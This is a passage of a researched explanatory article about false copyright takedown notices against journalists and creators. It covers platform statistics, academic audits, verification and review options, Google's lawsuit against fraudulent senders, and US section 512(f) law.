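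The other musician is Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina. In January she found AI-generated covers of her songs on her Spotify profile. In March someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through the music distributor Vydia and used them to claim several of Campbell's YouTube videos. The claims went through Content ID, a YouTube system that compares uploads with reference files supplied by rights holders. YouTube then told Campbell she would be sharing her revenue with the supposed owners.

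Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, denies that someone cloned Campbell's voice and then used the clone to claim her original recordings. In Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), he argues that Content ID needs an exact match, which an AI imitation wouldn't produce. He thinks someone noticed that she had never registered her recordings in the databases that distributors check, and registered them first.

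LaManna has an interest in playing the incident down, because the claims passed through his company. But his explanation is plausible, since copying a recording is easier than imitating it closely enough to trigger an automated match. Vydia withdrew the claims and banned the user. LaManna also said that only 0.02% of the more than six million claims Vydia had filed were found to be invalid. That is about 1,200 claims, not counting any that the victims never noticed or contested.

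### Whether AI-written notices have silenced critics

The evidence that AI-generated notices have suppressed critics is weak. Most of those publicly identified concern piracy. During the 2026 World Cup, for example, TorrentFreak's *AI-Generated 'FIFA World Cup' DMCA Notices Ask Google to Delist Pirate Sites* reported on a series of notices aimed at illegal streams. The closest case involving critics is still the Chinese operation with its AI-generated screenshots, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the operators had sent the reports or that the screenshots had persuaded anyone.

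Nothing in the Press Gazette notices shows that a chatbot wrote them. They are fluent and full of legal phrases, and the March notice, which Techdirt reproduces, calls the magazine "the infringing party (hereinafter referred to as 'Infringer')". But lawyers and people imitating them wrote like that long before chatbots did. The wording that the two notices share also suggests a reused stock text, though a chatbot may have written that text originally.

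We would also expect a lack of confirmed cases if careful senders were using AI successfully. The Lumen archive records the text of a notice, not how someone wrote it, and researchers have found many campaigns because the senders carelessly repeated themselves. They would be less likely to detect a campaign of well-written, varied notices. But crude notices like those against Press Gazette still work often enough that many senders may see no need to improve them.

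## Can review keep up with the volume?

Google received 734 takedown notices in the three and a half years to August 2005, according to a 2021 research review by Erickson and Kretschmer. One lawyer could have read all of them, but in 2025 senders reported more than five billion links to Google Search, close to 10,000 a minute. A false notice against a news article now arrives among millions of reports about pirated books and films.

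### What the figures count

Google's public data cover links that senders report through its copyright web form for Search. TorrentFreak breaks down the 2025 total:

- Google removed about 54% from its results;
- about 35% were not in its index, the database of pages it can show in results;
- about 8% repeated earlier reports;
- Google took no action on about 3%, generally because it had spotted a problem.

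One sender, Link-Busters, reported 3.2 billion of the links, mostly on behalf of book publishers. The runner-up, Rivendell, reported about 420 million.

Google's dashboard stopped updating in early May 2026, but the company still updates the raw data behind it. Van der Sar used that data in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* to count 5.25 billion links from the start of 2026 to November 28, or about 15.8 million a day, up from roughly 14 million in 2025. The pace dropped in the autumn, mainly because Link-Busters, for unknown reasons, went from about 10 million links a day in late September to fewer than 25,000 a day in early October.

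Other services receive far fewer requests and report very different results. Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests* shows that Bing accepted removal requests for 99.71% of the links reported in the first half of 2026. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report H2 2025* covers material stored for customers, and counts a report as acted on if either Cloudflare or the customer took action. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report H1 2025* gives earlier figures.

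| Service and period | Received | Share acted on | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search, 2025 | over 5 billion links | 54% | faxes, letters and other Google products |
| Bing, January–June 2026 | 254.7 million links | 99.71% | requests that failed a preliminary check |
| Cloudflare hosting, July–December 2024 | 11,508 reports | 12% | reports judged to be spam |
| Cloudflare hosting, January–June 2025 | 124,872 reports | 44% | reports judged to be spam |
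| Cloudflare hosting, July–December 2025 | 121,681 reports | 56% | reports judged to be spam |

WordPress.com, by contrast, rejected 86% of its copyright notices outright in the second half of 2025.

### Why acceptance rates differ

Much of the gap between Google and Bing comes from what each company counts. Excluding duplicates and links that were not in its index, Google removed 54 of every 57 links, or about 95%. Bing's rate looks higher partly because Microsoft doesn't count requests that it judged noncompliant before entering them in its tracking system. Microsoft doesn't publish the number of those requests, so nobody outside the company can calculate the true rejection rate.

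When a takedown notice lists a link that isn't in Google's index, Google doesn't refuse the request. It processes the link so that the page won't appear in search results if Google finds it later. A false notice could therefore keep a page out of search results without counting as a removal.

The rates also depend on who is sending the reports. The share of links reported to Google that were not in its index rose from about a quarter in May 2026 to 54% in November. Van der Sar attributes this largely to Aylo, Pornhub's parent company, which reported 130 million links in November. In every month since May, at least 80% of Aylo's links were not in the index. There is no sign that senders became more or less honest over this period.

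Cloudflare went from acting on 12% of reports to acting on 56% within a year. During that time, it gave several large rights holders a direct software connection for reporting pirated streams, along with feedback on the quality of their reports. The number of reports rose more than tenfold, and most of the new ones were presumably about sports piracy, which the arrangement was meant to address.

Even a low rate of action may reflect how actions are counted. Cloudflare received 23,280 trademark reports in late 2025 and recorded action on only 17% of them, but it handled many of the others as phishing and counted the action in that category. A copyright report can also be recorded as not acted on because someone had already dealt with the material.

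Another difference is whether a service counts links or notices. The 3.4 billion links that Google has received since its dashboard froze came in 11.9 million requests, an average of nearly 290 links each. Bing's average is about 43. If a service accepts a notice listing 999 links to pirated films and rejects one listing a single link to a news article, it has accepted 99.9% of the links but only half the notices. A false notice against one article therefore barely affects a rate based on links, but it counts as much as a bulk complaint in WordPress.com's rate, which is based on notices.

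Services also differ in how closely they review notices. Automattic's staff review notices to WordPress.com by hand. Google says its teams check each valid notice for completeness and other problems, but admits it can't always verify a request. Its average processing time is about six hours. TorrentFreak thinks an algorithm probably approves the removal of most links unless something is clearly wrong. In the first half of 2025, Cloudflare used automation for 97% of the copyright reports it acted on, with a median time of under an hour. People handled reports about matters other than phishing and streaming, which took a median of 5.7 days.

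Abusive removal requests to YouTube are more common when anyone can send them. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals* gives early figures from 2021. YouTube removed material in response to 83.8% of requests sent through its public web form and classified 8.6% as abusive. The removal rate was 99.3% for a similar form open only to approved senders. In late 2023, Google still found attempted abuse ten times as common in the public form as in its restricted removal tools.

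An acceptance rate is the share of notices a service approves, so a notice based on a backdated copy that fools the reviewer counts the same as an honest complaint. A service could reach 100% by approving everything, so a high rate doesn't show that its reviews are accurate.

### How many reviewers it would take

Suppose Google had a person look at every link for one minute. At five billion links a year, or about 13.7 million a day, this would take about 228,000 hours of work a day, or roughly 28,500 eight-hour shifts. Because links also arrive at weekends, Google would need about 40,000 people working five days a week, before allowing for holidays or training.

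A reviewer could catch crude fakes like the notices against Press Gazette in a minute, but not a convincing backdated copy of an article. If checking domain records and web archives took fifteen minutes per link, Google would need about 600,000 reviewers.

Checking every link that carefully would waste reviewers' time. Link-Busters sent nearly two-thirds of the 2025 links, and TorrentFreak says it has a good record because it sticks to a small group of sites, mostly unauthorised online libraries. A reviewer who had checked a thousand links to one of those libraries would learn little from the next thousand. Google could save its reviewers for unusual cases, but software would have to find those cases.

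### Finding rare attacks with a filter

If that software were right 99.9% of the time, it would still make five million mistakes a year, or nearly 14,000 a day. It would also have trouble finding attacks on journalism, because they are rare.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50,000 of the five billion links reported in a year, or one in 100,000, come from such attacks. A filter that flagged 99.9% of these for human review and correctly passed 99.9% of the rest would flag 49,950 links from attacks and about five million others. Reviewers would have to check about a hundred links for every one that came from an attack.

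Google could probably afford that. At fifteen minutes per flagged link, it would need about 430 reviewers on shift each day. Building a filter that catches 99.9% of the attacks would be harder. Software can learn to recognise a pirate site it has seen many times, but a well-made fake notice from an unfamiliar sender looks like a complaint from an honest small publisher.

Overall accuracy doesn't help much in judging such a filter. A filter that caught only half of the 50,000 attacks would miss 25,000 and still be right about 99.9% of the time. One that flagged nothing would miss all 50,000 and be right 99.999% of the time. The share of attacks a filter catches is a better measure of whether it protects critics, but a platform can't calculate that share without knowing how many attacks it missed.

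The mistakes probably also affect some sites more than others. TorrentFreak praises Google for usually catching mistaken reports against IMDb, Wikipedia and The New York Times, but those sites have an audience and reputation that a new outlet run by exiled reporters may lack. Google does catch some attacks on obscure critics. It lists a request from an American company to delist an employee's blog posts about unfair treatment, and several from people who objected to negative comments about themselves. It rejected all of these, but the list can't include requests that fooled it.

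Extra reports make review harder even when they are nonsense. Automattic had this problem with Enforcity, and Cloudflare warns that language models make it easier to produce large numbers of poor or malicious reports.

### What audits have found

Researchers have to check the claims themselves to learn how often notices are wrong. Erickson and Kretschmer describe an early test, from 2004, in which researchers put lawful material on simulated web pages and sent service providers takedown notices for it. The providers removed the material in nearly all cases. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019), a study of complaints in the Lumen archive, cites an audit of 320 notices in which 20% of senders made weak copyright claims, and reports consistent results of its own.

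The most detailed audit is by Urban and colleagues, first published in 2016. They drew a random sample of 1,826 from the more than 108 million removal requests that Lumen received between May and October 2013, counting each link as a separate request. They and a team of law students checked the sample by hand.

In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material clearly didn't match the work that the sender claimed to own. At that rate, the full set would contain about 4.5 million fundamentally flawed requests over six months. One notice meant to protect the singer Usher's music targeted a film called *The House of Usher*. Another, for the television series *Girls*, targeted an episode of *New Girl*.

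A larger share of the requests, 28.4%, were of questionable validity. Some of these may have been justified, so the figure is not an error rate, though readers often quote it as one. The most common problem was that the request did not identify the work or the infringing material clearly enough, and a vague notice can still be about real piracy. Another 7.3% of the sample raised a possible fair use defence, which a court might not have accepted.

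The study may also have missed errors. In 26% of cases the reviewers couldn't examine the targeted material because it was no longer online, and they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Lumen's data was also incomplete, because Google had withheld duplicates and some of the requests it rejected.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects to news reports that nearly 30% of all piracy notices are problematic, because the study behind them sampled mostly notices to Google. The objection is right, and the study itself warns against applying its results to other services. Google and the Sloan Foundation helped pay for the research, but according to the study, neither directed the work or saw the results before publication. Anyone who looks up a notice like the Usher one in the archive can also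 see the mismatch.

The main sample contains almost no evidence about journalism. About two of the 1,826 requests (0.1%) targeted news sites, and another 0.3% targeted personal websites and blogs. The researchers would have needed a much larger sample to learn how accurate notices against reporters are.

Urban and colleagues' separate study of Google Image Search is more relevant, because those notices mostly targeted social media, blogs and personal websites. About 70% of the 1,732 requests were questionable. One person sent more than half of the requests, and the researchers thought all of hers were probably invalid. Excluding her requests, 36.8% were still questionable. People who send a few notices on their own behalf may therefore make more mistakes than professional firms, though most of these mistakes may not be attempts at censorship.

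All of this evidence dates from 2013, and the senders have changed since then. Link-Busters, now the largest sender, was working mainly for small record labels at the time. Erickson and Kretschmer think accuracy has improved since Google introduced structured forms and special access for regular senders. That is plausible, but 95% of the requests in the main 2013 sample already came from members of Google's programme for such senders.

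More recently, Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) tested YouTube's automated matching system, Content ID, in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*. They uploaded music whose copyright status they had already established and recorded which pieces the system claimed. Their preliminary draft reports that the software was generally good at recognising the music, but that nearly half of the uploads that should have drawn no claim drew one, often because the ownership information in the database was incomplete or unverified. For example, YouTube doesn't require rights holders to say when a copyright expires, so claims can continue after it has expired.

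Most Content ID claims redirect advertising money and leave the video online, so these results can't be used as an error rate for takedown notices. But they show that better matching doesn't solve the problem of false ownership claims, including those made with backdated copies.

### Why few counter-notices don't prove few errors

Cloudflare recorded no counter-notices or appeals against the 67,941 copyright reports it acted on in the second half of 2025. It had recorded four in the previous six months. These low counts would indicate an almost perfect system only if everyone who lost lawful material objected.

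Some of the silence probably reflects accurate reports. A person streaming a pirated football match has no defence to offer, and the match will be over long before the statutory waiting period ends. Some customers had also removed the material themselves. Cloudflare's customers seem able to find the appeals process, since they filed 840 appeals over phishing in the same half-year. But a business that Cloudflare wrongly labels as a phishing site has an urgent reason to appeal, and it doesn't risk a copyright lawsuit by doing so.

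When Urban and colleagues interviewed and surveyed services and rights holders, only one respondent reported receiving more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Some large services that handled thousands of notices reported none. Services said users knew little about copyright law and were afraid of being sued by a media company. One service, which closes accounts after three strikes, found that users typically ignored the first two but were much keener to object to the third. The third notice was no more likely to be wrong than the others, but by then the user could lose the account.

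People can't object to a removal they don't know about. Google says it is extremely difficult to notify the owners of websites it delists, because it often doesn't know who they are. It notifies those who have registered with Search Console, its service for website owners. Others may have to spot the missing page themselves or find the takedown notice in the Lumen database.

Counter-notices are more common on YouTube, where uploaders receive a notification and can respond through their accounts. According to Google, uploaders in late 2023 contested over 7% of removal requests sent through the open web form, but under 2% of those sent through the restricted removal tools. This fits the higher rate of abuse in the open form, so counter-notices provide some information about errors, though they can't be used to count them.

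Arnórsson and colleagues note that in 2025 uploaders disputed only 0.51% of roughly 2.5 billion Content ID claims. Of those disputes, 67%, or about 8.5 million, ended in the uploader's favour. Many of these claims may have been errors, though uploaders usually won because the claimant let the claim go or didn't answer within 30 days. The 67% rate shouldn't be applied to undisputed claims, because uploaders with a strong case are the most likely to object.

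Counter-notices can be false too. One rights holder in Urban and colleagues' research sent Google nearly 9,000 notices over two years and received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from its own administrative errors. The other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that it believed knew it would never sue them there.

A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers set the incentives themselves. Erickson and Kretschmer describe one from 2018 by Fiala and Husovec, in which service providers tended to remove too much and creators tended not to dispute the removals. When the researchers added another way to resolve disputes, providers made fewer mistakes and creators earned more.

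## How can platforms stop false notices without blocking genuine ones?

Platforms cannot examine every notice closely, so they have to decide which senders to trust. In a statement that Waugh quotes, Google said "the vast majority" of its copyright removals come from reporters with "a proven track record of submitting valid takedowns".

Pedro Dias, the former Google search specialist, told Waugh that Google does little to verify senders' identities, and called the lack of checks "bonkers". Press Gazette also reports that Google often doesn't tell publishers when it removes their pages.

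Google and its critics can both be right. In Urban and colleagues' main sample from 2013, 95% of requests came from members of Google's programme for regular senders. If the same share applied to the links reported in 2025, senders outside the programme would have reported about 250 million of them, and an attack on a critic would most likely be among those reports.

### Checking who is sending the notice

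Google's copyright web form requires a Google account. The form asks for a name, an email address, a country, the original work and the links to remove, according to Google's *Complaint* (2023), which began a lawsuit against two alleged abusers. The sender signs by typing a name that must match the one at the top of the form, but this doesn't verify the sender's identity.

Google's *Misuse Policy* requires people who file on someone else's behalf to provide proof of authorisation. An impostor can avoid that requirement by claiming to be the owner. Dan Neidle of Tax Policy Associates complained that Google accepts notices without checking that the sender exists. In mid-2026 Search Engine Roundtable, a news site for the search trade, passed on a report of a notice from someone who apparently lived on an uninhabited island near Antarctica.

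Google could ask senders for an identity document, or for proof that they control the website where the original work appeared. The second check is less intrusive, and Google already verifies site owners for Search Console. It would probably have stopped the senders who posed as Investigate Europe, but not someone who puts a backdated copy on their own site. Requiring identity documents would deter more people, but a removal firm could pay somebody to sign in their own name, and an impostor may have a copy of the victim's document, as the attackers in Azerbaijan did.

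Stricter checks also carry a legal risk. Section 512 doesn't require proof of identity, so a service that ignores a complete notice because the sender won't supply a passport could lose its safe harbor for that material. This may explain why Google still lets copyright owners it has suspended from its web forms send removal requests by post.

### Who would lose from stricter checks

Some honest senders have good reasons to hide their identity. Suppose a woman's former partner publishes an intimate photograph that she took of herself. She owns the copyright and can send a notice, but she may not want him to learn her new surname or address. Google warns senders on its form that it may pass a copy to the Lumen archive, which often leaves the sender's name visible. A harassment victim who reports threats may also fear retaliation. Small creators may instead lack a registered company, a lawyer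 or an identity document that an American firm knows how to check.

Platforms have a strong reason not to demand the same proof from everyone who sends a notice. Even a day's delay in removing an intimate image can do lasting harm, while removing one by mistake usually does the public little harm. A platform can hide the image immediately and check the claim afterwards. A copyright complaint about a long investigation into a gambling company is rarely so urgent, and a mistaken removal harms readers much more. The platform can therefore decide how much to check based on what the sender wants removed.

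An abuser might label an unwelcome article as an intimate image or a threat to get it removed faster. A reviewer who opens the page can usually see that the article is neither, but only if the platform has someone check soon after the removal.

Platforms can also verify a sender without passing the details on to the target. That works well for reports of threats or intimate images, because the platform can judge the material itself. It works less well for copyright, because the target can't answer a claim without knowing who claims to own the work. Small creators would still face some delay. Platforms could reduce it by accepting evidence that a creator is likely to have, such as the original photograph file, instead of company papers.

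### Trusted submitters

Google Search has a Trusted Copyright Removal Program for trusted submitters, senders whose notices get faster or bulk handling because of their past record. According to *Beyond the DMCA* (Donaldson, 2017), Google created the program because small senders made proportionately more errors and wanted a simple form, while large ones wanted to send links in bulk and needed a different kind of oversight.

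YouTube has several copyright tools with different access requirements. Anyone can use its public web form. One valid takedown notice qualifies a user for the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for copies of their videos. Google says over 7,700 partners had access to Content ID in late 2023. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that many other rights holders would like Content ID, but YouTube restricts it partly because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos.

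Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* has the best public evidence on how these levels differ. It covers videos that senders asked YouTube to remove between July and December 2023.

| Tool | Removed | Rejected as abuse | Rejected as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 86.30% | 6.17% | 6.48% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 94.93% | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise Webform | 98.60% | 0.00% | 1.34% |

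The differences are large, but the table counts only abuse that YouTube's reviewers recognised. If they check trusted senders less closely, they will find less abuse among them. YouTube also chose who could use the restricted tools, so the figures don't show that the tools made anyone more honest. YouTube still classed over 6% of requests made through the open form as abusive in 2025.

A patient abuser could send genuine notices to build a record, or hire a firm that already has one. Trusted senders also make mistakes, which their tools can spread widely. Google describes a case in which a news channel uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover to Content ID and ended up making claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own.

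Sorting notices by the sender's record delays newcomers with genuine claims. A photographer who sends her first notice has no record, and neither does an impostor with a new account. Putting both in the slower queue is reasonable if the wait is a day or two, but not if it is months.

### Limiting volume and linking accounts

Courtney Radsch suggests limiting how many claims a sender can file at one time. That might have slowed DRF Corp, which had filed more than 10,000 requests and was named as the sender of the notice against Press Gazette's second story. But it would also slow a performer whose videos appear on hundreds of pirate sites, and it wouldn't stop someone with a single grudge, who needs only one successful notice.

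Google's policy focuses on how many bad requests a sender makes. Google typically gives a written warning first, then suspends the sender for six months and closes their new requests without assessing them. For deliberate fraud, it may suspend a sender indefinitely and without warning. Law firms and agencies that file for many clients must verify every notice, and Google tells them not to rely on automated scraping without independent review. Suspended senders can appeal, which usually takes up to ten business days. EU law requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices.

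Google's policy gives no figures for suspensions, so it's hard to tell how strictly the company applies it. The policy forbids suspended senders from coming back under another name, but Google can enforce that only if it recognises them.

A platform can look for shared contact details, repeated wording or a common set of targets to recognise returning senders. Two Azerbaijani outlets asked Meta to do this and treat a series of complaints as one possible attack. But unrelated clients of one law firm may also share an address and a standard letter, and forty people who see the same death threat may all report it within an hour. A platform that treats every such group as coordinated abuse will ignore some of its most reliable reports.

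A platform could keep a record of the articles that notices target. Once a reviewer has cleared an article, the platform can attach that decision to any later notice against it, whatever name the sender uses. Abusers would then have to invent a new claim each time, while a genuine owner's new claim would still be reviewed, by someone better informed about the article.

### Google's lawsuit over fraudulent notices

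Fraud can continue for a long time across many accounts. In 2023, Google sued Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who it believed lived in Vietnam, in a federal court in California, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of fraudulent notices. The notices targeted more than 117,000 web addresses, an average of about 1,800 per account, and Google suspected fraud in notices against another half a million. The targets were online shops, particularly T-shirt sellers, and Google believed the two men were connected with rival shops.

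According to the complaint, the senders posed as Amazon, Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and the Los Angeles Lakers, among others. They sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name. Google nevertheless delisted many of the pages. The senders targeted over 35,000 pages belonging to one large advertiser between August and December 2022, and the advertiser lost more than $5 million in revenue. Google put its own loss from that episode at $2 million to $3 million. It was also more candid than in its statement about proven track records, acknowledging that a request with all the legally required items "likely will trigger removal".

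Google said it sued the men to stop them, deter others and raise awareness. Its announcement, *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, describes the removal of "over 100,000 businesses' websites". That exaggerates the damage, because the complaint counts individual web addresses, nearly a third of which belonged to one customer.

Neither man responded to Google's lawsuit, so no trial tested the allegations. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, Judge Davila (2024) permanently barred them from sending false ownership claims to Google and from creating Google accounts. TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers* reports that Google had argued it had no other legal way to stop them. But the ban on new accounts depends on Google noticing when either man opens one under a false name.

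Google's complaint asked for damages as well as a ban, but the company sought no money when it requested a judgment against the absent men. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* doubted the injunction would have much effect on other scammers. By mid-2026, Search Engine Roundtable thought the problem had only grown since the lawsuit and that some companies were blackmailing websites with fake notices. This impression is based on complaints the site receives, not a count. Still, nothing suggests the lawsuit deterred many people.

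The two men had cost Google advertising revenue. A false notice against a small investigative site costs Google almost nothing, so critics probably can't expect Google to sue for them.

### Comparing publication dates

Backdated copies of a post leave traces that a platform could check before it removes the original. In 2021 someone used a backdated copy to support a takedown notice against Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing scams. According to Writer Beware's *The Case of the Purloined Blog Post*, the source code of the site hosting the copy showed that all its posts dated from between December 2020 and March 2021, whatever dates they displayed. The copy went up on January 26, the same day its supposed author sent the notice. Writer Beware included this evidence in a counter-notice, and Google restored the original post.

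A platform could automatically check web archives and domain records, and question any supposed original dated before its domain was registered. Google could also check its own records, since its software visited more than 20 billion pages a day in 2017 and may well have visited the real article before the copy.

YouTube lists the "backdater" among its common types of abuser, so its reviewers know about backdating. No platform has said publicly that it routinely checks web archives, and the evidence that such checks work comes from investigators who ran them after a removal. Waugh reports that in 2023 backdated copies led to repeated notices against Byline Times, a British investigative site, over its reporting about Russia.

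These checks would also flag some honest senders. A publisher that moves to a new domain may keep the old dates on its articles, and web archives often miss small sites. A platform should therefore ask the sender about a suspicious date rather than treat it as proof of fraud. An abuser could avoid suspicious dates by buying an older domain, or by impersonating the real author and naming the real article as the original.

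### Extra review for news sites

Radsch proposes requiring anyone who files a claim against a journalistic outlet to provide evidence of their copyright. Platforms could go further and send all such claims to experienced reviewers. This wouldn't add much to the total workload, since only about 0.1% of requests in Urban and colleagues' main sample targeted news sites. Waugh, citing research that Radsch refers to, gives an estimate that 100 Google reviewers handle more than a million requests a day. If that is right, reviewers need more time, because each would have under three seconds per request in an eight-hour shift.

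People can catch political misuse when they review notices. Donaldson gives several examples of mistaken or abusive complaints. One came from someone who claimed to be a candidate in Egypt and wanted Google to delist news reports about his arrest record. Another came from a physician who claimed copyright in his signature, which appeared on a document about the suspension of his medical licence.

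YouTube also asks some claimants to confirm that they have considered fair use or a similar exception. If they don't answer adequately, the video stays up. Google's example is a company that complains about a video using parts of its advert to criticise it. This question is one of the few defences that can work against a real copyright owner, who would pass an identity check. But YouTube refused only 0.42% of web-form requests on this ground in late 2023, and a determined company can give the answer YouTube wants.

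Deciding what counts as a news site is also hard. A list of established newspapers would leave out bloggers and new outlets in exile, who are less able to defend themselves, but if anyone could join, the list would soon include the fake news sites that publish backdated copies. The burden would fall on freelance photographers, among others, because news sites sometimes use their pictures without paying.

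### Telling the target and restoring the page

A target who hears about a notice before removal can point out what the reviewer missed. After X forwarded the two forged police requests, Indian digital-rights groups were able to go to court. But advance warning also gives a pirate site time to move its files to a new address, and it can help an abusive former partner work out who complained. For most copyright claims against articles, a short warning would do little harm. For intimate images, it would make more sense to tell the uploader at the time of removal, without naming the person who sent the notice.

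Google's Search Console alerts don't always arrive promptly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Are Google Search Console DMCA Takedown Notifications Broken?* (2021) describes a developer who learned only much later that a false notice had removed his free tool from search results. Dias estimates that site owners who rely on these alerts will miss about 80% of the notices in a sustained attack, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at that number. Google could write directly to owners who haven't registered, since many news sites publish an address for corrections, as Press Gazette does under its articles.

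When Google removes a search result, it can put a message at the bottom of the search page with a link to the notice on Lumen, so readers may learn of the removal before the publisher does. Helsinki Times found such messages where its own articles should have been.

Restoring pages quickly limits the damage when a platform accepts a false notice. Google Search doesn't have to observe the statutory waiting period for hosted material, so it could restore an obviously original article within hours. Dias says owners usually wait at least two weeks, and a couple of months if several notices target the same page.

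The delay can affect more than one page. In 2017, according to Donaldson, Google lowered a whole domain's search ranking as removals from it grew, and automatically barred removed pages from its AdSense ad network. He doesn't say whether a successful counter-notice reversed these effects.

YouTube checks counter-notices before forwarding them to the claimant, and in late 2023 it declined to forward 75.8% of them. Many were probably hopeless, like Google's example of an uploader whose only defence was having credited the copyright owner. But YouTube also rejected both counter-notices from Samantha Shokin, who had sung and recorded the traditional song in her video herself. Fewer than 1% of counter-notices led to a lawsuit, so an uploader whose counter-notice YouTube forwards has a good chance of getting the video back.

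Google could judge the targets of notices by their record, as it does with senders. If a site has years of original reporting and has won several counter-notices, Google could restore its pages first and examine the dispute afterwards. Doing this for every site that asks would let pirates put their files back just as easily.

### Publishing the notices

Publishing takedown notices lets outsiders find patterns that the platform missed, although it doesn't prevent a removal. Wendy Seltzer founded the Lumen archive in 2002 under the name Chilling Effects. By mid-2019 it held about twelve million notices that referred to nearly four billion web addresses. Researchers used its records to link notices through repeated phrases and fake news sites.

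Companies choose whether to contribute notices to Lumen's archive. Lumen's *Researchers* lists Google, Wikipedia, Medium, Vimeo, DuckDuckGo and Meta among the contributors, while Radsch told Waugh that Meta, unlike Google, doesn't index all its requests. Both could be accurate, because a company can share some notices and keep others. Microsoft, TikTok and Cloudflare aren't on the list, but they may still contribute. Lumen gives the names only as examples, and it still calls X "Twitter", so the list isn't a reliable guide to who contributes today. The archive is also little help against mass reporting, because it collects legal complaints.

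Publishing takedown notices can expose dishonest senders, but it can also hurt honest ones. Lumen tries to remove email addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers, but usually keeps the copyright owner's name and the link to the disputed material. If someone wants an intimate photograph removed, publishing those details could lead new viewers to it. Other senders have less sympathetic reasons for disliking the publicity. According to Google, one content-protection company asked it to delist pages that reproduced a client's earlier removal requests, and Google refused.

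In 2020 Lumen removed exact web addresses from the public versions of copyright notices. Members of the public can now see one full notice per email address every 24 hours. Someone with one email address would need about six months to read 180 notices, the number that Neidle found with identical text. Adam Holland, Lumen's project manager, said at the time that the changes responded to concerns that people were using the archive as a directory of pirated material. He also said that the changes would reduce the staff's workload and that researchers would lose nothing.

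Researchers can apply to Lumen for access that lets them search and download notices in bulk. In February 2026 Lumen turned down a journalist who wanted to study one prolific sender and publish the results, a dispute she describes in Hacking But Legal's *Lumen’s Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations*. Lumen told her that her plans did "not align" with its goals and mission, although it says it gives credentials to people planning public journalism. It didn't answer when she asked for an explanation.

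Lumen may have had a good reason for the refusal that it preferred not to discuss, and a single account from the person refused doesn't show that it is protecting anyone. But its terms let it refuse access for any reason and don't describe an appeal, which is a weakness in an archive that many investigations depend on. Lumen could give a short written reason for each refusal with little effort. Google's figures are hard to use instead, because the up-to-date data comes only as a 16-gigabyte download.

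### Using AI to screen notices

Cloudflare uses machine learning to deal with the volume of abuse reports. In 2024 it expanded its automated responses to reports of phishing and other technical abuse. It says these systems identify genuine abuse more accurately, but it hasn't published error rates.

Cloudflare's work on pirated streams shows where automated checks can help. Cloudflare compared rights holders' reports with its internal data before acting on them. Information from the reports also helped it identify more suspicious accounts, and it closed 21,000. Streaming video uses far more bandwidth than an ordinary web page, so Cloudflare's traffic data gives it independent evidence of what a customer is doing, but that data wouldn't show who wrote an article first.

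AI could still help with notices against articles by opening both pages, comparing the text, looking up the domains and preparing a summary for a reviewer. Fairly simple software would have detected that the article in The Verge and the Reddit post bore little resemblance to the Press Gazette stories they had supposedly inspired. Detecting a convincing backdated copy would also require the date checks.

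An AI system trained on a platform's past decisions might repeat the mistakes in them, since reviewers accepted some false notices as valid. It might also learn to treat clumsy English as a sign of fraud, which would hurt an honest photographer who writes poor English more than a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write the notice. Platforms would therefore do better to use AI to choose which notices need a closer look than to let it reject them.

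No platform has published a test of how well AI recognises false notices against journalism. Google could test a system on a mix of notices that led to removals it later reversed and genuine complaints from small senders, then report how many of each the system flagged as false.

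## What does the law do about false notices?

A platform that spots a false notice can reject it and close the sender's account, but it can't order the sender to compensate the person whose work was taken down. In the United States, getting compensation usually requires a lawsuit under section 512(f) of the DMCA, which Congress wrote to deter false notices. Both the target and the service that relied on the notice can sue, but these lawsuits are rare and seldom succeed.

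### What a target has to prove and can recover

According to Holcomb (2021), in *Enttech Media Group LLC v. Okularity, Inc. et al*, a ruling by a federal judge in California, the target has to show that:

1. the sender knowingly and materially misrepresented that infringement had occurred;
2. the service relied on the misrepresentation;
3. the target suffered an injury as a result.

A false notice that the platform rejects gives the target no claim, however long the target spent answering it. Most of the litigation is about the word "knowingly". Someone who sends a notice based on a backdated copy knows the notice is false, but a company that owns ten seconds of footage and wrongly thinks a critic can't use them may believe its notice is true.

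A target who wins can recover damages, costs and attorneys' fees. The law sets no minimum award, so a critic whose page disappeared for a week may have little to claim. In 2015 a California court ordered a press officer for Straight Pride UK to pay $25,084. The officer, who never appeared in court, had used a copyright notice to remove a student journalist's blog post about the group. Only $960 of the award was for the journalist's time. Most of the rest covered the legal fees of Automattic, which hosted the blog and sued alongside the journalist.

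A critic silenced just before an election needs a quick court order more than money. In September 2026, a federal court in Texas held in *Parmar v. Google* that section 512(f) provides only for damages and can't support an emergency order. Law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* covers the ruling and lists older cases in which courts did order senders to stop sending notices or withdraw them.

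Section 512(f) can also block claims under other laws. Later that month, an Oregon court let an artist pursue a 512(f) claim against a rival for getting her work removed from Etsy and Shopify. But the court dismissed her state-law claim that the rival had interfered with her business, because Section 512(f) displaces it. Suing under a different law therefore won't always let a target avoid having to prove that the sender knew the notice was false.

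### From "should have known" to honest belief

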